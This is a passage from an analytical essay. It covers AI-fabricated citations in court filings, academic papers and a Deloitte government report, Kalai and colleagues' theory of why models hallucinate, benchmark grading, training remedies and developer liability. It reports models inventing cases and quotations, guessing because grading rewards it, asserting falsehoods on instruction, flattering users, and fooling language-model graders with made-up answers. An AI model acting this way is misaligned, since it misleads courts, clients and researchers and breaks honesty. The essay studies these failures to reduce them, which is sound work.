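In another California case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog that lived with his former partner. Her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His own lawyer didn't notice they were fake and cited them in a proposed order that the trial judge adopted. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres had given up his right to complain because his lawyer had drafted the order.

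Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". He is right that they shouldn't be fined. The lawyer in *Nuvola* had only failed to notice someone else's fabrication. That may be poor service to a client, who pays a lawyer to find the weak points in the other side's argument, but it doesn't mislead the judge. Torres's lawyer had put the fake cases into a document of her own, so Wilkinson's objection doesn't apply to her.

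The refusal of fees in *Noland* is harder to defend. The winning side had to answer a frivolous appeal whether or not it spotted the fakes, and the court could have awarded fees for that work without paying for detection work that nobody had done. It makes more sense to reward lawyers who check, as Judge Failla did when she ordered Steven Feldman to pay the lawyers who had exposed his use of AI.

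Lawyers who report an opponent's fabrications may face objections from that opponent. The Delaware Court of Chancery recounts that in *Leiske*, the defense identified the fabrications five days after Rollo's side filed the brief. According to Brinsa, Rollo's side complained that the defense had gone to the court without discussing the matter first. The judge replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" when fabricated quotations were before a court.

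But opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch faulty citations. Kearney's staff identified eight in *Lifetime Well*, and the opposing lawyers flagged only one. In *Withers*, neither side noticed the other's faulty citations.

Judges also sign documents that their staff have drafted. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion, in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix, contained invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Wingate's order, which blocked a state law on diversity programs in schools, named people who were not parties to the case. He initially described such mistakes as clerical.

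Both judges gave their explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them about AI. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the court had published a draft before the usual review.

Neals and Anderson each said that a junior member of staff had used AI without their knowledge. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so nobody could fine Neals or Wingate under it. The parties did have a remedy, because a judge can withdraw a ruling and a higher court can overturn it. Judges who demand a prompt and candid account from lawyers should give one themselves, but these two took about three months to explain what had happened. Wingate has since required a second, independent review of each draft and printed copies of the cases it cites, a practice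 law firms would do well to copy.

### Professors and their doctoral students

A doctoral supervisor who co-authors a student's paper is in much the same position as a lawyer who signs a junior's brief. In October 2025 Paul Yip, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, published a paper on the city's fertility with his doctoral student Bai Yiming. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist. Ngo (2025) reports in *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* that, according to Yip, the lead author had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. Yip was the corresponding author, who deals with the journal. He said he learned of the problem only after the allegations had spread online.

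Yip apologized for both of them, resigned as associate dean and left his research committees. The publisher retracted the paper and admitted that its editors had not verified the references either. The university also began disciplinary proceedings against the student, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Lead to Academic Misconduct at University of Hong Kong*.

Thompson is wary of leaders who publicly take responsibility, because they often suffer little and the gesture can end the search for others at fault. Neither happened here. But a resignation from an administrative post is little help in judging what Yip should have done as an author.

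He could have discovered the problem in a few minutes. If 20 of 61 references are fake, looking up five at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one fake. In a more typical paper, with one fake among 51 references, five lookups would find it only about 10% of the time. A quick sample is therefore a good way to find out whether a student has checked anything at all, but not to make sure that a list contains no fakes.

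Norway's national commission considered a supervisor's duty more closely in case 2026/6, the companion to the doctoral candidate's case. The professor who appealed was the candidate's main supervisor and second author on both articles. The university's integrity committee had found the professor guilty of misconduct too, reasoning that a co-author is responsible for the whole article.

The professor replied that the candidate had written the passages with the false references, and that academics do not check their co-authors' references. The university's pro-rector for research had admitted never doing so. In Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026), the commission cleared the professor of misconduct for the same reason it cleared the candidate, but did not accept the argument about academic custom.

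The commission reasoned that a supervisor alone does not have to detect every error in references that look genuine. Under the ICMJE recommendations, however, a co-author is by default jointly responsible for the entire article, and authors who want to divide that responsibility should agree on it in a way they can document. An experienced researcher who is both supervisor and co-author must take more care than someone in only one of those roles. In an earlier case, the commission had found such a person grossly negligent for missing plagiarism. It expected less here because the breach was less serious and the references looked real. But five fake references in one article counted against the professor, as they had against the candidate, and the commission found "a certain degree of negligence".

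That result is fair, though one of Granskingsutvalget's reasons for it is not. The professor had led the correction of the articles, and Granskingsutvalget inferred that someone with no responsibility for the errors would not have been expected to help. But ICMJE expects such help even from authors who did nothing wrong. If boards treat it as a sign of guilt, co-authors will have a reason not to help correct errors.

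The commission took a position between the Danish board, which cleared researchers who had no duty to write the introduction that a consultancy had drafted, and arXiv, which generally bans all of a paper's authors. Letting authors agree in writing on how to divide the work would make it easier to tell who should have checked the references, and would prevent a professor from later blaming a student for a task that nobody had assigned. The commission found no systemic failure at the university, but told it to make supervisors more aware of their duties, especially when they are co-authors.

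### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consulting firms sell research under the firm's name, so readers may not know who drafted a passage. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a professor he knew of with a book she had not written. It also cited other works that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that its team had used an OpenAI model. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000 or a little over a fifth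 of the contract, while the model's developer paid nothing.

The corrections did not reassure Rudge. In places the new version replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. The Norwegian commission had taken similar corrections as a sign that the false references mattered little. But a government that pays for research is entitled to evidence as well as true claims.

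Deloitte answered for the report as a firm, which makes sense financially because the department had hired the firm, not an individual consultant. Thompson accepts financial penalties for organizations but objects to stopping there, because every member is then equally blamed or equally excused, regardless of what each did. The department, which published the report without noticing the fabrications, could address this in its next contract by requiring a named partner to confirm that someone has opened every source.

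## Why models invent sources confidently and what training can change

Deloitte's team, like nearly everyone else in these cases, could have caught the invented references by looking them up. Developers might also reduce the problem by training models to invent fewer sources or to indicate when they have none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that the first stage of training leaves a model with some unavoidable errors, and that later stages fail to remove them because developers rely on tests that reward guessing.

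"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test in which three chatbots, none of which searched the web, were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university is right, but the thesis dates from 2001 and has a different title. DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. Anyone who copied one of these answers into a paper would have published a fabricated reference.

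### Judging statements and generating them

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions, be useful and avoid falsehoods. The first half of the argument concerns only base models.

Its central idea is that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Take all statements of the form "this person's birthday is that date", and a test that involves sorting a mix of them into true and false. Half the test items are true statements from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/*w*, where *w* is the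 number of possible false statements, and as rejecting it otherwise.

Let *m* be the share of test items the model gets wrong, and *e* the share of false statements in the text it generates. If *v* is the number of true statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

*e* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*w* − *d*,

where *d* is a measure of miscalibration explained below.

The proof adds up the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept false statements. Each statement it accepts has a probability above 1/*w*, so a model that accepts a tenth of all false statements must generate false statements at least a tenth of the time. The second is to reject true statements. If a calibrated model rejects a tenth of the training statements, then about a tenth of what it generates also consists of statements with a probability of at most 1/*w*. Nearly all of these must be false, because there are only *v* true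 statements and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/*w*. The inequality has a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The quantity *d* measures how far a model departs from a weak version of this. It is the difference between the share of training statements and the share of the model's own output to which the model gives a probability above 1/*w*. Pretraining pushes *d* towards zero, because a model that gave these likelier statements too much or too little total probability could imitate the text better by scaling their probabilities down or up. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training.

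For birthdays, *v*/*w* is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will generate false ones. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so *m* is small and base models rarely misspell words.

### Facts that appear once

The inequality doesn't show which facts a model will get wrong. For facts without any pattern, an old statistical idea of Alan Turing's gives an estimate. The share of things seen only once is a good guide to how much one has not seen at all. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%.

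In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. The precise theorem is weaker than that. With *s* for the share of facts that appear once and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

*e* ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *d*.

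With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, a calibrated model must be wrong at least about 18% of the time. With one million examples, that minimum falls below 8%. The bound applies to any training algorithm, so a developer can't lower it by training a larger model on the same examples. It is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is barely higher than *s* when the number of examples is large.

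Citations resemble birthdays in that the page on which a court decision begins is nearly arbitrary, and many minor decisions may appear only once in the text a model learns from. But the theorem assumes that each right answer is random, unrelated to the others and written in only one way, which is only roughly true of citations. Volume numbers rise over time, so a model that has learned the year of a decision can come close to the right volume. An article's title is related to its subject, which helps explain why invented titles sound so apt. These patterns make a guess more plausible but not much more likely to be right.

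The theory explains less about errors involving sources that are in front of the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted one. The answer was in the question, so V3 wasn't missing a rare fact, and a better model solved the problem. The false quotations in *United States v. Farris* may be closer to this case than to the birthdays, because Steven Howe's tool could search real decisions.

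### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, although some writers have concluded that they are, sometimes citing results like this theorem. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also imitate its training text poorly, because people seldom admit ignorance there. Its departure from that text, *d*, would therefore be large, and the inequality would allow its error rate, *e*, to be zero.

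The example shows that hallucination is avoidable, but the program that avoids it is useless for most questions. Other theorists have proved a general version of this trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either generate some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These theorems do not show whether post-training can find an acceptable compromise in practice.

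Some of the theory's assumptions are unrealistic, but more realistic ones would strengthen its argument. The theory shows that a base model would generate errors even if its training text contained none. Real training text includes myths, typing errors and by now many fabricated references, which a model may repeat. The theory also assumes that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Lawyers probably ask about obscure points more often, since they already know the famous cases.

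### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about facts it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues think it mostly doesn't because of how developers score models on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead the grader to score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

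Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right. If the score counts only correct answers, the second model scores 70 and the first 60, even though the second also gave 30 false answers. A developer who chooses by score will choose the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

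*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for giving it. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining when it does not.

Consider a model that is 60% sure of a citation:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
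| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the earlier example would score 60 + 10 − 90, or −20, and the cautious one would still score 60.

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers in this way, and researchers had also penalized errors in specialized hallucination tests. The proposal is new mainly because the instructions would state the threshold and the mainstream benchmarks would adopt it. When the threshold is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the hidden penalty. A single model can adapt to any stated threshold, and a tester can check whether it does.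 At a threshold of 0.9, for instance, at least nine in ten of the answers it chooses to give should be right.

The right threshold for legal citations is surely high. When a model abstains, a lawyer spends some minutes finding a case another way, but a fake case that reaches a judge can cost thousands of dollars. If a wrong citation does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold *t* should be 0.99. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect such harms, but think it impractical to work them out for every problem and group of users.

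The paper's explanation of why guessing survives is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, and the paper includes no experiment in which a developer changes the grading and then finds fewer hallucinations. Developers also choose their own training rewards, and nothing forces them to copy a public benchmark's scoring, even if they later want a good position on the leaderboard. The paper's answer is that a more honest model would look worse on most tests, so its advantages would be "drowned out". That explains why a company would hesitate to train one, but it doesn't show that the company had no choice.

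Another difficulty is that the scoring rule only helps a model that can tell how likely it is to be right. There is reasonable evidence that models can, up to a point. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, reported some of it, and later researchers have found signs of a coming error both in a model's internal activity and in the consistency of its answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers was a better warning than anything in the answers themselves. Steven Schwartz might have learned more by asking ChatGPT several times who had decided *Varghese* and on what date than by asking it whether the case was real.

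### Penalizing wrong answers in training

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a training question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, an occasional lucky guess is enough to make guessing more likely.

The simplest remedy is to use three scores. TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, these scores set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Even a perfectly trained model would still offer a citation with an estimated 60% chance of being right, so a developer of legal software would want a larger penalty for wrong answers.

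A larger penalty also makes the model withhold more correct answers. Suppose it correctly estimates that each of 100 citations has a 60% chance of being true. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, it should withhold all of them, which prevents about 40 false citations but loses about 60 true ones. Better training can't remove this loss if the model's information stays the same, because that information doesn't distinguish the true citations from the false ones. The model can reduce the number of doubtful citations only by learning more or looking things up.

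Heavy penalties for wrong answers can also make a model too cautious. If it abstains on every attempt at a certain kind of question, every attempt gets the same score, so training has no better attempt to reinforce, even when some answers would have been right. Starting with a small penalty and raising it later might avoid this. Grading errors are another problem, because language models do much of the grading and sometimes mark a confident, made-up answer as correct, which trains the model to make up convincing answers.

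Developers can also teach abstention by example. *R-Tuning*, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to express doubt about questions beyond what it has learned. Developers could instead teach the model the missing facts, but Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that simple additional training on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. A vendor that trains a model on more law reports to reduce false citations might therefore increase them.

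### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that abstains below a fixed threshold hides some information, since a user cannot tell an answer that is 76% likely from one that is 99% likely. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence with each answer. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The reward is

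*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade rain forecasts. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer stated with the same confidence earns −0.81.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². For the citation with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives only 0.2. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This requires the first part of the formula, because with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

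In principle, a developer can reward a model for well-calibrated confidence without making its answers less accurate, and users can then set their own thresholds. A legal research tool could hide every citation with less than 95% confidence, or list the doubtful ones first so that a lawyer with little time starts with them.

But calibration is an average, so it can mislead the people who most need it. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 citations and gets 900 right, so that it looks perfectly calibrated. It might have got 94% right on 900 citations to famous decisions and 54% right on 100 citations to obscure ones. For a lawyer who works in an obscure field, the model's "90%" would be little better than a coin toss. Developers would have to test calibration specifically on citations, including rare ones, before anyone could rely on the number.

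Stated confidence can also be awkward to read. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. A vaguer answer is often more honest and useful. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true of Kalai's birthday, and "I recall an appeals court decision on this point but not its name" would give a lawyer something to search for.

### Training a model to search

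Models can learn to look up a reference, as an unsure person would, instead of relying on memory. In an early example from 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to use a simple web browser, collect passages and write an answer that cited them. People compared the answers, and their preferences helped set the reward.

Several studies have found that search reduces hallucinations, as the theory would suggest, since a fact that appeared once or never in the training text may be easy to find on the web. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. A search for a case that supports a hopeless argument will often fail because no such case exists. Schwartz wanted support for such an argument when he asked ChatGPT for more and more cases.

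During training, a developer could use a program to look up millions of citations and penalize the model for each one that matches no existing source. Penalizing citations of real sources that don't support the claim is harder, because a grader has to read each source. If the grader is a language model, the trained model may learn to satisfy it with a passage that only sounds relevant.

A model that is often penalized in training for citing nonexistent sources, but seldom for citing irrelevant ones, can do well by attaching a real source to whatever it was going to write anyway. Invented sources should therefore become rare sooner than misattributed ones. The appeals court's remark that the problem now often appears as false quotations and misstatements of law is consistent with this, but lawyers checking more carefully for nonexistent cases would have the same effect.

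### What developers and testers report

Factual errors have become less common, but the published error rates depend heavily on the test. Memory benchmarks use short questions that models must answer without searching. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, with 1,000 questions, after finding wrong labels and repeated questions in an older OpenAI set. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, answered 72.1%.

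OpenAI's reported hallucination rates also fell during 2025 for the reasoning versions of three models that are now old. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, repeats figures that Mashable took from the company's documentation: 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, with a lower rate when the model could browse the web.

FACTS, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, has separate parts for memory and search. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The two parts use different questions, so the gaps do not measure exactly how much search helps. Google DeepMind's comparison of two model generations is more informative, with errors falling by 35% on the memory part and 55% on the search part from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. About one in six of Gemini 3 Pro's answers was still not correct with search.

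GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the memory questions, according to The Decoder. Since it got 55.8% right, it must have been wrong on about 31%. Of the questions it attempted, it answered about 64% correctly. It gave wrong answers more than twice as often as it declined, which was still far from the behavior that a high threshold would reward.

Since then, at least one prominent benchmark has adopted grading similar to what Kalai and colleagues wanted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, cites their paper and penalizes wrong answers relative to abstentions. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, and abstentions don't lower the score. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. In 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the current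 version than on the first.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, although it was among the most accurate models overall. When it lacked the answer, it almost always made one up. The 91% is not the share of all its answers that were false.

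The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 75%. Another with 30 right, 10 wrong and 60 abstentions has a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 14%. The first model is better for trivia, but a lawyer who cannot check everything might prefer the second.

Newer models do not always abstain more than older ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were wrong at least as often as they were right, which is about what one would expect from guesses near a confidence threshold of 0.5.

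Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something false when instructed to and the harm seemed low. Calibration would not prevent this, because a model can estimate the truth accurately and still give a false answer. A company that builds a product on such a model could weaken the model's honesty with a careless instruction, such as telling it to always supply a supporting authority.

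Improving factual accuracy may also affect a model's tone. Anthropic says hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. Users who find a cautious model tiresome can switch to a bolder one, so the developer of a cautious model risks losing customers as well as benchmark points.

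A percentage improvement is hard to interpret without a starting rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 10% of claims to 4.75%, or from 1% to about 0.5%, and a lawyer would treat those two models differently. The test was also OpenAI's own, and the result depends on the prompts it chose.

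Outsiders have criticized how AI companies report hallucination rates. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave the model's best score at any level of effort, which is a poor guide for a user who gets one answer at whatever effort the product selects. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the technical report did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark. Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticized Google for giving no rate for that model.

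OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The caution concerned alignment tests, but it applies equally to tests of factual accuracy. Most of the factual benchmarks test whether a model can supply a name, a date or a number. They don't test requests for a reading list on an obscure question or a brief for a weak case, which tend to produce invented sources. In the closest measurements, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had invented 6.57% of legal citations, and ChatGPT-5 had invented 7.13% of orthopaedic references. Both models date from 2025, and the current rate may be far lower. A developer could measure it cheaply by asking each new model for several thousand citations, with and without search, and publish how many do not exist.

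### When invented sources become rare

Even if training reduces invented citations to one in a thousand, a model can still cite real sources that do not support what it wrote. The most capable models show signs of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting a literature review, but criticized it for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" and for overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Fable 5.2, the version for general use, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

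An author may accurately cite a paper that is only superficially relevant, so such a citation is not necessarily a misattribution. But the two problems are similar, and a reader needs the same skill to notice either. A database search will confirm that the paper exists, which will make the citation look sounder than it is. The users in the biological exercise were experts who could recognize a weak connection, but a student or a person without a lawyer often could not.

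The scoring rule can in principle cover these errors too. Kalai and colleagues count any response that contains a falsehood as an error, which would include a false account of what a case held. They acknowledge that this scores a long brief with one small mistake the same as one full of mistakes. A more useful grader would score each citation separately and require a supporting sentence from the source. A model could then earn credit for saying that it had found a relevant decision but no passage that states the rule. Lawyers and scientists often need this partial abstention more than a flat "I don't know".

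Better models may also lead people to conclude that checking citations is a waste of time. When 6.57% of citations are invented, someone who spends a minute looking up each one finds a fake about every 15 minutes. When one in a thousand is invented, finding a fake takes almost 17 hours on average. At that rate, a lawyer who checks ten briefs with 30 citations each has a 74% chance of finding no fakes.

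Complacency can cancel a moderate improvement in a model, but not a very large one. If a model invents 6.57% of its citations and a lawyer catches 95% of the fakes, about 0.33% of all the citations are fakes the lawyer misses. If a better model invents 1% and the lawyer, feeling safer, catches only half, that share rises to 0.5%, so more fakes reach the court than before. But if a model invents only 0.1%, even a lawyer who never checks would file fewer fakes than the careful user of the old model.

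The calculation is less favorable for misattributed sources. People usually discover them when they open a source for another reason, such as confirming that it exists. Suppose a model invents 0.1% of its citations and misattributes 3%. A lawyer who stops opening cases because they always turn out to be real will let through nearly all of the 3%. The lawyer has no warning of this from using the model, because invented citations, which were easier to notice, have become rare.

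Several people in the cases so far had reasons to feel safe, though none has said they skipped checking because they had carefully studied error rates. Howe had a well-known legal product, and Richard Rollo was leading his firm's test of an AI search tool when he filed fabricated quotations. These individual cases do not show that lawyers in general check less as their tools improve. Researchers could test this by planting the same number of misattributed cases in drafts from tools of differing reliability and counting how many the lawyers reviewing each draft catch.

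Automatic checkers would face a similar problem. At a rate of one fake in a thousand, only about one in twelve of the imaginary checker's flags would be correct, compared with about one in five on PubMed Central, and editors would soon learn to ignore them.

Where checking is still necessary, developers can make it easier by displaying the supporting passage beside each claim. This makes a ten-minute reading much shorter, at least for simple points of law. The passage has to come directly from the database, because a model that retypes it may alter the words. The lawyer would still have to read the surrounding pages when the meaning depends on them.

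## Whether the model's developer shares the responsibility

In the cases so far, lawyers have paid fines and Deloitte has repaid part of its fee, but the companies behind the models, including OpenAI, Google and Thomson Reuters, have paid nothing. The signer's duty to check does not settle whether the developer should share the cost. If a garage fits a faulty brake without inspecting it, the injured driver may have a claim against both the garage and the manufacturer.

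### The argument for a duty

The case for a developer's duty rests on three premises:

1. Developers can foresee that their models will invent sources.
2. They can foresee that many users will not check.
3. They can prevent much of the harm more cheaply than millions of users can.

If all three are true, it seems reasonable to require developers to take those cheap precautions.

American law generally makes careless people pay only for harm they could have foreseen. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points out that a developer cannot predict which hallucination a model will produce in reply to a new question. It also cites the scholar Lior's reply that such failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single one is. Lior's reply seems right. A restaurant that leaves chicken in the sun cannot predict which customer will fall ill, but that would not excuse it. OpenAI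 could not have predicted that ChatGPT would invent the *Varghese* case, but it now publishes hallucination rates for its models.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk. The paper uses this point mainly against lawyers who say a fake case surprised them, but it also says that claims against vendors may become viable.

Developers can answer the second premise by pointing to their warnings. ChatGPT displays a warning that it makes mistakes, so anyone who relies on its answers without checking them has ignored plain advice. But a general warning does not identify which of ten citations is false. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, explains that the tone of an answer does not reliably indicate whether it has any basis. The court decisions in Damien Charlotin's database show that developers should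 plan for users who skip the check.

American courts call a later act that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability a superseding cause. Ordinary carelessness usually doesn't count if the first wrongdoer should have expected it, so a lawyer's failure to check a citation may not relieve a developer who was otherwise at fault. The developer has a stronger argument when the lawyer goes beyond carelessness, as Steven Schwartz did when he stood by *Varghese* after failing to find it. The argument doesn't apply when people represent themselves, and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by such people.

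The third premise is easiest to defend for sources that do not exist. Suppose users ask a model for 100 million citations a year. If they spent a minute looking up each one, and their time was worth $30 an hour, the checks would cost $50 million. An automatic lookup at one cent per citation would cost $1 million. It would save much less for misattributed sources, because someone still has to read them.

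No known training method or lookup removes every error, so a developer could reasonably object to a duty to guarantee accuracy. A duty of reasonable care requires only sensible precautions, so it can apply even if some errors remain. Carmakers, for example, have to fit seat belts even though people still die in crashes.

The most serious objection to developer liability is that it could suppress useful tools. A developer collects the same subscription whether its model helps a tenant avoid eviction or gives her nothing of value. If the developer had to pay for every harmful answer but could not charge for the full value of the good ones, it might make its model refuse legal questions altogether. People who cannot afford a lawyer would lose most. This is a good reason to limit what developers have to pay, but it does little to excuse them for skipping a lookup that costs one cent.

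### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the operators took much of the blame for failures that the systems' design had helped to cause.

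The description only partly fits a lawyer who files a fake case. Peter LoDuca had weeks to look up *Varghese* and could have left it out of the brief, whereas a pilot may have seconds to understand a failing autopilot. He had far more control than Elish's operators, and it was fair to hold him accountable. The description fits better when the person had less power or knowledge, like the law clerk whom Yen-Yi Anderson fired or a litigant who could not tell whether a real case supported her argument. Elish's warning also applies after a penalty, because if a court fines a lawyer and everyone treats the matter as closed, nobody asks why the tool presented an invented case as real.

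In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behavior. Nobody has that control over a machine that learns, so there may be nobody we can justly blame for what it does.

For documents, the person who signs can usually fill this gap. A lawyer doesn't have to predict what a model will write, because the lawyer can read it before filing. The gap is more troubling when a person without legal training files the document and an innocent opponent suffers the consequences. In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon (2026) asks who is responsible when AI practices law without a license, and fears for the legal profession if nobody is.

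Matthias was writing about moral blame, but the law can make a company pay without blaming it. For example, under the preamble to the European Union's new product liability rules, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known ruling on a developer's liability for a hallucination came in a defamation suit against OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT generated a false allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Walters sued in Georgia.

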